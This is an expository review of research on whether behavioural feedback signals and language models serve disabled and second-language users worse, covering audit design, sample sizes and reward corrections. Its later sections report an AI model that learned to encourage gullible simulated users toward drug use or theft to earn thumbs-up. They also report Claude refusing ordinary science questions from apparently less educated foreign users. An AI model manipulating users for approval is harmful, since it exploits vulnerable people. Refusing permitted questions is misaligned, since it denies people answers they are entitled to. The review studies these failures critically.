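A company could check whether its product serves blind users worse by comparing their average success rate with everyone else's. But if it calculates success from clicks or reading time, a gap could come from the quality of the results or from how blind people use a computer.

In an earlier example, one group was satisfied less often than another but copied answers almost five times as often, because both *b* (the chance of copying an unsatisfying answer) and J differed between the groups. Equal copy rates can be just as misleading, since the groups may still differ in how often they are satisfied.

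Suppose most users copy 15% of the answers that satisfy them and 5% of the rest, and 70% of answers satisfy them. They copy 12% of answers overall. Second-language readers copy 15% of the answers that satisfy them and 9% of the rest, because some paste confusing answers into a translator, and only 50% of answers satisfy them. They also copy 12% overall, so a dashboard of copy rates would show the two groups doing equally well.

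People who design exams and questionnaires call this problem differential item functioning. For example, a math question about baseball scores may be harder for students who have never watched baseball, even if they are equally good at math. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) warns that when items work differently across groups, part of a gap in scores may come from the measurement itself. Groups can differ in how readily they give a response, which resembles *b*, or in how strongly the response depends on the trait being measured, which resembles J. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes anchor items, which researchers use to put different groups on a common scale. An anchor should work the same way in every group, but none of the usual behavioral signals can safely be assumed to do so for disabled users.

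### The raw gap at Bing

Mehrotra and colleagues dealt with this problem in their audit of Bing, which looked for differences in satisfaction by age and gender. They used four behavioral metrics:

- Graded utility, a model's estimate of satisfaction based on the outcome of the search and the effort it took.
- Reformulation rate, the share of queries that users followed with a reworded one.
- Page click count, the number of clicks on a results page.
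- Successful click count, the number of clicked results that users kept open for more than 30 seconds.

For each age group, they averaged each metric within each query and then across queries, so that a few very popular searches would not dominate. Older users scored better on all four metrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, successful click count was 0 for under-18s and 0.31 for people aged 55 to 74. Men and women had similar scores.

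The age groups searched for different things, so these results alone don't show that Bing was failing young people. Navigational searches, which look for a particular website, were more common among older users (30%) than younger ones (13%). Younger users made more rare queries, which are generally harder for a search engine to answer.

### Three ways to account for behavior

The team first compared only nearly identical searches. It kept navigational queries that every group had made at least ten times. For each query, it found the result that most often got the final successful click, and kept only the searches that ended there. It also required the first eight results to be the same. This left 1.2 million of the audit's 32 million page views, from 617,000 of its 4 million users, and most of the gap between age groups disappeared. If Bing had been underserving young people generally, the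 gap should have remained.

However, matching leaves mostly popular searches, which search engines usually handle well. Keeping only searches that ended in a successful click also removes many of the failures, so if one group failed more often, the comparison could miss that. The method is therefore better at showing that successful searches look alike across groups than that the groups succeed equally often.

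The second method was a multilevel model, a statistical model that estimates effects for many small groups while letting them share information. It could use all kinds of queries:

expected metric = f⁻¹(α + β × query difficulty)

Each combination of age, gender and topic had its own α, the starting level, and its own β, the effect of difficulty. The function f adapts the equation to the type of metric, such as a count or a rate. To estimate difficulty, the researchers ranked queries by graded utility within each group, then averaged each query's percentile ranks across groups. This prevented a group with high scores on everything from making its own queries look easier.

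In the model, fitted to 1.4 million page views, gender had little effect. Age affected all four metrics, but older users had only a slight advantage. For successful clicks, that advantage was larger on difficult queries. The model does not account for intent, so it would treat a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who both type "retirement planning" as wanting the same thing.

For the third method, the researchers compared pairs of page views for the same query by users from different groups. They labeled one user as more satisfied only when the difference seemed too large for group habits to explain. If only one of the two users had reformulated the query, the other counted as more satisfied. Otherwise, the researchers required a gap of more than 0.4 in graded utility, which runs from −1 to 1, or of more than two successful clicks. Smaller gaps counted only if the same user scored higher on both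 metrics. The thresholds were 2.5 times the largest group effects estimated with the multilevel model.

The model fitted to these labels put older users slightly ahead across 2.7 billion pairs, but all the probabilities were close to 0.5, where 0.5 means no difference.

Even this small remainder could come from habits. A threshold of 0.4 allows for a habit that raises one group's graded utility by as much as 0.16. With a habit of that size, other variation has to add only 0.24 to put that group's user ahead by the threshold, but 0.56 to put the other user ahead by the same amount. The group with the habit will therefore come out ahead more often, even if both groups are equally satisfied.

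Mehrotra and colleagues also applied the third method to a competing search engine, using only page clicks from one week in 2011. Older users again scored slightly higher. Because two independently developed search engines showed the same pattern, the researchers suspected that their models had missed a difference between the groups, and they would not conclude that older users were more satisfied. Slower reading may explain the Bing result, because graded utility and successful clicks both depend on time thresholds, but it explains the competitor's result less well, because page clicks have no time threshold.

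The raw age gap therefore came mostly from differences in behavior rather than in satisfaction. The similar scores for men and women could also have been misleading, because an opposite difference in behavior can cancel out a real difference in satisfaction. Mehrotra and colleagues became reasonably confident that men and women were equally satisfied only after the matched comparison also showed no gap.

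### An audit for disability

Bing's users gave their age and gender when they registered. Most products have no such record of disability, and the audit's methods would work less well even if they did. Few queries would have ten searches from each group of disabled users. The pairwise rules would also count a group that rephrases more out of habit as less satisfied, because any difference in reformulation decides the comparison.

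A better audit would recruit volunteers who say which disabilities they have and which assistive technology they use. Everyone would use their own equipment to do the same tasks, such as finding the deadline for a tax form. After each task, they would say whether they were satisfied and how much effort it took. A grader who did not know the volunteer's group would check whether the answer was right. The product would record traces as usual, and the auditors would use them to calculate *a*, *b* and J for each group.

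The audit needs to check task success because satisfaction ratings can miss large differences in performance. *Implementing Recommendations From Web Accessibility Guidelines* (Schmutz, Sonderegger and Sauer, 2017) tested 55 people with visual impairments and 55 without on five tasks on a town's website. The visually impaired group completed 65% of the tasks and the other group 86%. Yet their average usability ratings were 3.4 and 3.5 out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The visually impaired group did report a significantly higher workload, so asking about effort may reveal differences that satisfaction ratings miss.

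Ratings, like clicks, can have a lower J for one group. *Usage of Subjective Scales in Accessibility Research* (Trewin, Marques and Guerreiro, 2015) compared how visually impaired people and students rated two telephone information systems, one easier to use than the other. The visually impaired participants' ratings were less sensitive to usability problems and less closely related to their performance. The paper also reports unusually positive ratings in accessibility studies where participants were not anonymous, especially for a new design that the researchers were proposing. An auditor should therefore collect ratings anonymously and avoid presenting the product as their own work.

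An audit also needs to define success carefully. Schmutz and colleagues counted a task as failed after six minutes. Visually impaired participants took an average of 230 seconds per task and the others took 114, so the limit probably affected the visually impaired participants more. Some of the 21-point gap in completion may reflect slowness rather than inability to find the answer. An audit could record success without a time limit and report time separately.

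### How many people it would take

Suppose 80% of most users and 75% of screen-reader users are satisfied. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The rest is the random variation in the two groups' answers divided by the square of the difference, so halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

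Accessibility studies are much smaller. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) reviewed papers from two leading conferences between 2010 and 2019. Among the 451 that clearly reported participant numbers, the median sample of disabled or older people was 13. The median was 10 for people with motor or physical disabilities and 9 for autistic people. If satisfaction were 80% in one group, a study with 13 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if satisfaction in the other group were about 30% or lower.

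Recent studies are no larger. *Coral* (2026) tested a tool for following changes on web pages with 8 blind or low-vision people. *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* (2025) had 10 participants, and *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) had 15. Samples this small can show what goes wrong and how people respond to a prototype, but they can't establish whether one group is five percentage points less satisfied than another. Most accessibility research also doesn't compare disabled and nondisabled people. In the 2021 review, only 65 of 477 papers with user studies did.

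Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number of people needed, though ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from ten people. If the correlation between a person's answers were 0.3, auditors who gave each person ten tasks would still need about 400 people per group. That is a lot if they want separate results for users of screen readers, magnifiers, switches and voice control. Recruiting enough screen reader users may be possible, since WebAIM's 2026 survey reached 1,780 people, but answering a survey takes much less time than doing ten tasks.

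Estimating J is harder for groups that rarely produce the signal. Suppose 1,100 people per group do one task each and 80% are satisfied. For a group that copies 15% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, the estimated J would be 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.04. For a group that copies 3% and 1%, the estimated J would be 0.02, with a margin almost as large. The audit could show that the second group's J is lower, but could barely distinguish it from zero.

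Logged data might help make up for a small sample. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) notes that audits using only labeled data can be very imprecise for small groups, and proposes a way to add unlabeled data. An auditor could combine a few hundred people's ratings with many more traces from the same group. The traces would add precision only if they helped predict satisfaction, so they would help least in groups with a low J.

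### The closest attempts since 2017

No published audit since 2017 appears to combine all these features for disabled people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) came close to the necessary size. In that study, 23,404 people in the US and UK chatted with two language models at once and chose the better one. There were at least 1,848 comparisons in each of 22 groups, which covered age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but not disability.

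Their method shows which model each group prefers, but not whether the groups' preferred models serve them equally well. An AI judge also warned people about low-effort messages, such as single-word replies, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings. They removed less than 1.6% of participants, but this rule could exclude people who type with an assistive switch and have good reason to keep replies to one word.

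*How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users* (Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues, 2023) came closer in its design. The researchers had 66 people with visual impairments and 65 without do the same three tasks in an online vegetable shop: placing an order, finding out when orders closed and sending a question. Participants used their own assistive technology and had no time limit. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and said whether they thought they had succeeded, and the researchers checked whether they had.

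The visually impaired group completed 71% of the tasks and the other group 72%. Both groups gave an average satisfaction rating of 5.1 out of 7. Participants believed they had succeeded about 96% of the time, which means many failed without realizing it. An audit based on their own reports would have greatly overestimated success in both groups.

The similar completion rates are encouraging but imprecise. Individuals varied so much that the true rate for visually impaired users could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower than for other users to 10 points higher. Vollenwyder and colleagues also point out that participants needed solid computer skills to take part in an unsupervised online study, and most rated themselves as experienced. The study therefore probably missed the people who have the most trouble with online shops.

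The researchers randomly assigned people to a more or less accessible version of the shop, and found no significant difference in success or ratings. But in their written comments, visually impaired participants described more positive experiences with the more accessible version, so an audit should let people explain their ratings. The researchers also recorded how long each task took, but did not test whether time predicted satisfaction equally well in both groups, so the study gives no estimate of J.

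## Whether language models serve these users worse

To find out whether a chatbot serves blind people worse, researchers can add "I am blind" to a question and see how the answer changes. For non-native writers, they can rewrite the same request in weaker English. They can also ask disabled people or non-native writers to write the prompts or judge the answers. Most published tests use invented users or machine-written prompts, which let researchers make thousands of comparisons but show only how the text of an answer changes. The gaps they find range from tiny to large.

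### Adding a disability to the question

In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) put 500 questions from ten subjects to five models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-OSS, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Gemma. The models answered each question once with no information about the user and again after each of 26 disclosures of a disability. Ten disclosures were short statements, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other 16 were earlier requests in the same conversation, such as one for help with screen-reader settings.

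In one case, a user asked a model to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option. When the user had given no sign of being blind, the model derived it in full. When the user had first asked about the screen reader JAWS, the model compared options to insurance, left out every formula and ended by offering to go through the mathematics. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so the model had no need to omit them for a blind user.

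On average, a disclosure lowered the reading level of the answers from 12.7 to 11.8 US school grades. The researchers also had 100 students and professionals compare pairs of answers without knowing which one followed a disclosure. In 82.4% of 300 comparisons, they thought the answer given without a disclosure provided better access to the knowledge, and in 3.6% they preferred the other. This result may not hold across the study's 65,000 pairs if the ones they compared were not typical.

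The study's main indices are weaker evidence because they count losses but not gains. Suppose a model randomly writes either 8 or 10 formulas in answers of the same length, regardless of what the user discloses. The index records a loss of 0.2 when the number falls from 10 to 8, but 0 when it rises from 8 to 10, so the average loss is above zero even though disclosure has no effect. The researchers did not compare two answers to the same question when the user disclosed nothing, which would have shown how much of the index was noise.

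Noise might also explain why the index of lost content was almost the same for cognitive disabilities as for sensory and motor ones. Or the models might simplify their answers for anyone who mentions a disability. The 16 earlier requests also complicate the comparison, because the questions that disclosed no disability had no conversation before them. A chat about software settings might make the next answer more casual even if the user mentioned no disability in it.

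Upadhyay and colleagues also found simplified answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They tested these models on 66 combinations of question and disclosure that they had picked because the open models did badly on them, so the results show that newer commercial models can fail in the same way but not how often they do.

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) changed the subject of the question instead of the person asking. For example, one neutral question was how parents can support children's education at home, and the paired version was about children with vision impairments. The benchmark has 234 neutral questions and 2,106 versions that mention a disability. Another language model scored the answers of 21 models for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

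For GPT-4o, 49% of the disability questions scored at least 5% lower than their neutral versions, compared with 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures leave out the questions that scored higher, so they do not show how much quality fell on average. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B did score lower on average on questions about visual impairment. Its mistakes included recommending text-to-speech software for people with hearing impairments and wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments. These are bad answers for anyone who asks about a disability, including parents and teachers who do not have one.

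### Answers that disabled people judged

In the workshops behind DisaBench, more than 100 disabled people helped decide what should count as harm. Kim and colleagues then put 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two annotators from a team of four judged each of the 525 answers. The team's members had experience of limited mobility, neurodiversity, mental illness or low vision. Annotators disagreed on 27% of the answers, most often about advice on identity and denial of rights, and a fifth person settled the disagreements.

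In the final assessment, 23.6% of the answers were judged harmful, with rates for individual models ranging from 16% for Phi-4 to 32% for Llama 4 Maverick. More than half of the prompts were designed to provoke harm, but 13.9% of the answers to ordinary requests were also judged harmful. One answer told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. In another case, a person who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside, and the model provided it. A satisfaction signal could easily count that answer as a success because it did what the user requested.

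Harm was more common in answers about vision (37.3%) than in answers about neurodiversity and learning (17.5%). Kim and colleagues wrote every prompt to target a kind of harm, so the rates do not describe everyday use. They also did not ask matching questions that did not involve a disability. DisaBench therefore shows that models give disabled people harmful answers, but not how much worse these are than the answers other people get.

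In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) compared the advice language models gave with and without a statement such as "I am autistic" in the prompt. They wrote dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day, based on 12 stereotypes, and used language models to produce 120 variations of each. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, gave 345,000 answers in total. The researchers then asked autistic people about the results.

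The disclosure changed advice about social invitations the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and 74.4% with it. Across the six models, the disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as common. Most of the models also became more likely to recommend avoiding confrontation, staying home instead of going on a date, and making familiar choices. The disclosure made little difference in dilemmas about intelligence or honesty.

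To check whether stereotypes explained these changes, the researchers ran the same dilemmas with users who said they had the stereotypical trait or its opposite. For some stereotypes, stating the trait changed the advice in much the same way as disclosing autism. Averaged over all 12 stereotypes, however, the match was weak for every model, so something other than these stereotypes must explain much of the change.

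Whether the new advice is worse depends on the person. An autistic user who finds crowded bars painful may be glad that the model suggests staying home, while one who is lonely may lose a chance to make friends. In interviews, Wohn and colleagues showed 11 autistic adults charts of the results and pairs of answers with and without the disclosure. Some found the adapted advice affirming, while others found it infantilizing or worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics", and another complained that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

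Interviews like these are a better guide to what counts as bad advice than an automated score. But the participants commented on examples the researchers chose, not on their own conversations. They did not act on the advice, so the study cannot show how it would have affected their lives.

### Weaker English and non-native writers

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is the most recent large test of wording. It uses requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, such as to edit a text or write a story, which a language model translated into English of varying quality. Each translation had a separate target level, from 1 to 4, for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. Thirty-four open-weight models answered the same 5,000 translations. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation as the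 reference for what the user had wanted.

Improving one quality of the prompt by one level raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Going from the lowest level to the highest would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Part of this effect is unsurprising, because the instructions for the lowest level of content called for vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request usually gets a worse answer whoever writes it. Human checkers gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some translations lost information. But spelling and punctuation also affected the scores, even though they change the meaning of a request much less.

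The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match the prompt's organization and vocabulary. Someone who asks for a cover letter in basic English may get a correct letter that is still too plain for the job. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first answer, before the user could ask for a better one.

Learners' mistakes may matter less than how the request is framed. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes an experiment that added such mistakes to translation prompts. Spelling mistakes reduced quality, but phrase-level mistakes did not. Quality varied more with the choice of prompt than with the mistakes in it. This is only partly reassuring, because people writing in a second language may also choose less effective prompts.

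Both of these experiments imitated non-native English. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) instead paid 124 native and non-native speakers to write more than 12,000 prompts. Each writer saw a task and the answer that the prompt should produce. In one task, they wrote a food review to match a given rating, and the model had to infer the rating.

The differences were small and went both ways. On tasks with a definite right answer, GPT-4o was correct 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. On the food reviews, it was correct 77% of the time for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers. The models often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers had intended. On tasks such as paraphrasing and writing articles, all five models did slightly better overall for non-native speakers. The researchers scored these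 answers by how closely each matched the model's answer to the original prompt, which favors people who stay close to the original wording, as non-native speakers did more often when paraphrasing.

A much larger gap appeared when the researchers told the models whether the writer was a native English speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet got 88% of the objective questions right for writers accurately labeled as native speakers and 63% for those accurately labeled as non-native. When the researchers swapped the labels, it got 63% right for native speakers labeled as non-native and 87% for non-native speakers labeled as native. The label therefore caused almost all of the drop. Sonnet had answered some of the questions in languages such as Spanish, French and Indonesian, although nobody had asked it to.

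These writers mostly had advanced English, so the results may be too optimistic for beginners. The models are also several generations old, and a current model might not make Sonnet's mistake.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short user biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies changed the user's stated identity and the wording together. One described Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", in broken English. The questions stayed in standard English. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described a non-native speaker.

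Accuracy fell most for foreign users with little education. In one comparison, Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% for an American with little education and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.8% for highly educated foreign users. For example, it refused to tell a villager who liked fishing when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle.

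Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly machine-written biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. Adding a biography can itself lower accuracy. Llama 3's score on the science questions fell from 88.7% to 67.4% when the biography described a highly educated American. Comparisons between biographies are therefore more informative than comparisons with no biography.

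### Benefits that users report

A chatbot can help a group a great deal and still serve it worse than it serves others. Most screen-reader users in WebAIM's 2026 survey use AI to describe images, which sighted people seldom need. For someone who used to wait for a friend to describe a photograph, even a description with mistakes may be a large improvement.

According to research that Wohn and colleagues review, autistic people use chatbots to manage their time, do their jobs, learn skills and talk through problems. Many value the advice because they see AI as objective and nonjudgmental. In one study, autistic participants preferred a chatbot to a person for advice about communicating at work. They liked its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. But practitioners who reviewed the advice thought that some of it could be misleading or harmful and that it often assumed a neurotypical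 point of view.

If the practitioners were right, a thumbs-up from these users would sometimes reward bad advice. Ratings from the blind readers who preferred a chatbot to a set of documents, though they learned less from it, would have the same problem. Reported benefits are good evidence that people want a product, but they don't rule out the possibility that it gives these users worse answers.

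Non-native writers benefit from the models' tolerance of mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues tested prompts full of errors, the models still gave answers with few errors, which is what someone drafting an English email needs. Zhou and colleagues also cite research showing that AI-assisted writing is growing fastest among scientists from non-English-speaking countries and among less established scientists. This growth is indirect evidence of a benefit, since people may also use these tools because journals demand polished English.

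### Possible causes

Training on behavior is one of at least five possible causes of these gaps. Another is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The causes can operate together, but each would have different observable effects.

| Possible cause | Where the gap should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral reward | After the developer adds the reward, even for users who reveal nothing about themselves | Removing or correcting the reward |
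| Pretraining text | Before any training on preferences | Changing the text |
| Annotators' tastes | In reward models that learn from paid comparisons | Choosing or instructing annotators differently |
| Overprotective safety training | In refusals and cautious advice, when a user seems vulnerable | Changing the safety examples |
| Inaccessible interface | In what users manage to do, even if the answers are equally good | Fixing the page or app |

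There is some evidence that the gap begins in pretraining. Wohn and colleagues cite a study that found stereotypes about autism in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Gaps also appear in models from many developers, which suggests a shared cause, and the developers' pretraining text probably overlaps more than their user data does. But the tests above used finished chatbots that had already been through several kinds of training. Running the same prompts on a model before and after each stage would show when the gap appears.

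The best evidence about annotators' tastes comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used software to translate everything into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. After translation, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, translation led a reward model to favor an answer that revealed a partner's phone PIN over one that refused.

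All 17 models also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones. This could reflect bias against the dialect or awkward translations. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most speakers of this dialect are native English speakers, so the results are only indirect evidence about people writing in a second language. They show that a reward model can be less accurate at judging answers in one variety of English even when it isn't trained on users' clicks. A reward based on paid comparisons also caused a similar problem at Meta, whose AI characters answered some Hindi speakers in English.

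Annotators might also prefer simpler, gentler answers when they know that a user is disabled, because such answers can seem considerate. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. Their own raters strongly preferred the fuller answers, but those raters did not know that the user had disclosed a disability. A direct test would show the disclosure to only some raters.

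Overprotective safety training best explains the refusals. When Claude refused to discuss nuclear power with less educated users from Iran, it was probably treating an ordinary science question as dangerous because of who seemed to be asking. The advice to autistic users to avoid parties and dates could have a similar cause. But safety training does not explain why a badly punctuated request for a short story gets a slightly worse story.

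None of these tests would detect an inaccessible interface, because the researchers collected the answers automatically. A screen-reader user may get an excellent answer but be unable to find it on the page, as happened to one JAWS user. Researchers have to watch people use the product to measure this problem.

Tests that add a disclosure to a prompt could also miss the effects of a behavioral reward. If the majority's preference for tables leads an assistant to give everyone tables, researchers who request a comparison with and without the sentence "I use a screen reader" may get the same table both times and conclude that there is no gap, even though the screen-reader user is worse off. They would have to assess how well each answer works for the person who receives it.

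Any of the other kinds of training could have caused a large gap after a disclosure, so the gap does not show that a behavioral reward caused it. Evidence from recommender systems and Meta's finding that user reactions were a biased guide to quality make the behavioral explanation plausible, but neither shows how much of the gap behavioral rewards account for.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

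In the closest experiment to a direct test, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to earn thumbs-up from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Users whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. Users whose notes suggested that they made their own decisions did not reward such encouragement.

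The model learned to encourage the gullible users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behavior only slightly.

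Thumbs-up had a negative J for the gullible users. The background notes let the model distinguish them from other users, so their own feedback determined the answers they got, even when they were only 2% of users. That feedback made their answers worse.

The same thing could happen to second-language readers who copy difficult answers into a translator. If their writing shows that they are learners, a model rewarded when users copy its answers could learn to give harder English specifically to them. This is an inference from the simulation, since Williams and colleagues did not test non-native or disabled users and designed the feedback to be exploitable.

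None of the experiments described here trained a model on the real behavior of disabled or non-native users and then compared how well it served them. Han and colleagues' test of a reward for hearts came close, but it did not compare groups of users.

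## Correcting the reward for differences between users

Developers can correct a behavioral reward in several ways, some of which require knowing more about each user than others. They can adjust for slow reading using only an account's history, but to stop a majority from outvoting a smaller group, they usually need to know who belongs to that group. None of the experiments described below includes results on how well its correction works for disabled people or second-language readers.

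### Comparing users with themselves

A developer can divide the time someone spends on an answer by the time that person usually spends on an answer of the same length. In the earlier example, one person read 238 words a minute and another 139, so the 30-second rule gave them different labels when both left a 400-word answer at the 90th word. But both had spent 22.5% of the time they would need for the whole answer, so any cutoff based on that percentage gives them the same label. The developer can correct the error this way without knowing why someone reads slowly.

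The same correction works for copying. In the first weighting example, the large group copied about 12.1% of all answers and the small group 2%. If the company divides each person's copies by their usual rate, a copy from the small group counts about six times as much as one from the large group. The small group then contributes 0.05 × 0.012/0.020 = 0.030 in favor of version A, and the large group contributes 0.95 × 0.002/0.121 = 0.016 in favor of version B, so version A, which satisfies more people, now scores higher.

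Dividing by how often each user acts makes the reward noisier and easier to game. Someone who copies 2% of answers has a 13% chance of copying none of the first 100, and the company can't divide by a measured rate of zero. A seller could also open accounts that almost never click, then use them to click on the seller's own products, and each of those clicks would count for a lot. Limiting how much one action can count would reduce both problems but weaken the correction for people who rarely act.

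A new user has no usual rate yet, so the product has to start from the average across all users. As a result, it misinterprets slow readers' behavior most in their first sessions, when they may be deciding whether to stay.

Shared devices cause a different error. If the two readers above use one account equally, the account's average reading time for a 400-word answer is 137 seconds. When each reads an answer in full, the faster reader seems to spend 74% of the usual time on it and the slower reader 126%.

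A person's own reading speed also changes. If multiple sclerosis doubles someone's reading time one day, a reward based on reading time would score every answer that day as twice as interesting. Comparing answers within one session would help, much as Montague and colleagues' touch recognizers worked better when matched to the current session, but a session may contain only two or three answers.

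The most serious problem with comparing people to their own usual behavior is that this baseline already includes the effects of poor service. Suppose two people read 139 words a minute, receive 400-word answers, and abandon the ones they don't finish after 39 seconds. One finishes 80% of her answers and averages 146 seconds per answer. The other finishes only 20% and averages 66 seconds. An abandoned answer then scores 27% of the usual time for the first person and 59% for the second, so the same failure looks better when it happens to the person the product serves worse.

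### Estimating who would have reacted

People who never react have a usual rate of zero, so dividing by it cannot help them. ImplicitRM, the 2026 method for training on clicks and copying, tries to avoid treating their silence as dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

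Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act, and Y is 1 if the log contains a copy. The log contains a copy only when Y* and T are both 1, so the other three combinations of Y* and T look identical in the log.

The method estimates how likely each of those three explanations is. Let *p* be the estimated chance that the user likes the answer and *t* the estimated chance that they would act. If there is no copy, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

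*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Suppose *p* is 0.7. People often copy factual answers they like, so *t* might be 0.9 for a factual question. If the user doesn't copy the answer, there is then a 19% chance that they liked it. In casual conversation *t* might be 0.2, which raises the chance to 65%. A simpler method would label both uncopied answers as failures.

Two small networks on top of a language model estimate *p* and *t*. Call the result of the formula *q*, and set *q* to 1 for copied answers. The preference network trains to minimize the average of

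−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The other network has a matching objective for *t*. After each update, the method recalculates *q* from the new estimates and repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which answers already had ratings, so they could check its predictions. They compared it with a model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked. On the first dataset, the method explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12% for the other model. It explained 52% compared with 15% on the second, and 79% compared with 55% on the third. When they stopped the method from adapting *t* to each answer, its result on the third dataset fell from 79% to 65%.

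However, the copies were simulated. The program always generated a copy if the rating was favorable and had a 50% chance of generating one otherwise. It then hid or revealed copies at random to control how many favorable answers had one. The simulation did not include differences between users in how hard they found copying.

ImplicitRM also estimates *t* from the prompt and the response alone. If a mouse user and a switch user ask the same question and get the same answer, the method assigns both the same *t*. It can learn that people seldom copy jokes, but not that a particular user seldom copies anything.

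Adding the user would require an account identifier or a feature such as past feedback rate, and enough interactions to estimate each person's *t*. It would also require independent evidence of satisfaction, because a copy rate of 14% could equally come from a person who likes 70% of answers and copies 20% of those, or from one who likes 20% and copies 70% of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but copy data alone cannot confirm that they are. Occasional ratings from the same user could help distinguish the two cases.

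Even a perfect estimate would only partly make up for a missing preference. For someone who can never copy, *t* is 0 and the formula returns *p*, the model's existing guess. That person's silence no longer counts against the answer, but the model still learns nothing about what they want.

The method also assumes that people copy only what they like, which means *b* is 0 for everyone in the earlier notation. This assumption fails for a second-language reader who copies confusing answers into a translator, and for a person with a tremor who hits the copy button by accident. Wang and colleagues leave misclicks to future work.

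### Learning what each person's behavior means

A more ambitious approach lets the same action mean different things for different people. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues (2023) developed a method that starts without a rule for what most actions mean.

Suppose a news app shows a blind reader one of ten articles, each with a 10% chance of being chosen. A model then estimates from her behavior alone how likely it is that she saw each article. If she restarts every article from the top because she keeps losing her place, restarting doesn't help identify the article, and the estimates stay near 10%. If she restarts mainly when she gets the football report, the model might estimate a 45% chance that she saw that article when she restarts. The method then infers that she had a strong reaction to it.

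The threshold for a strong reaction is twice the original chance, here 20%. It follows from an assumption that users are indifferent to more than half of what a random system would show them. If a reader is indifferent, Bayes' rule gives

P(article | behavior) ≤ P(article) / P(indifferent) < 2 × P(article)

A probability above 20% therefore rules out indifference, but it does not show whether she loved the football report or hated it. To tell the two apart, the method needs at least one signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike button, and it treats other strong reactions as mostly positive.

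The method also assumes that each person expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction in the same way for all content, and that each action reveals which of the three they feel. A reader who copies plain answers to keep them and difficult ones to translate them violates this. Another assumption is that every dissatisfied user is equally likely to give the negative signal. If someone cannot reach the dislike button, the method could score their strong dislikes as enthusiasm.

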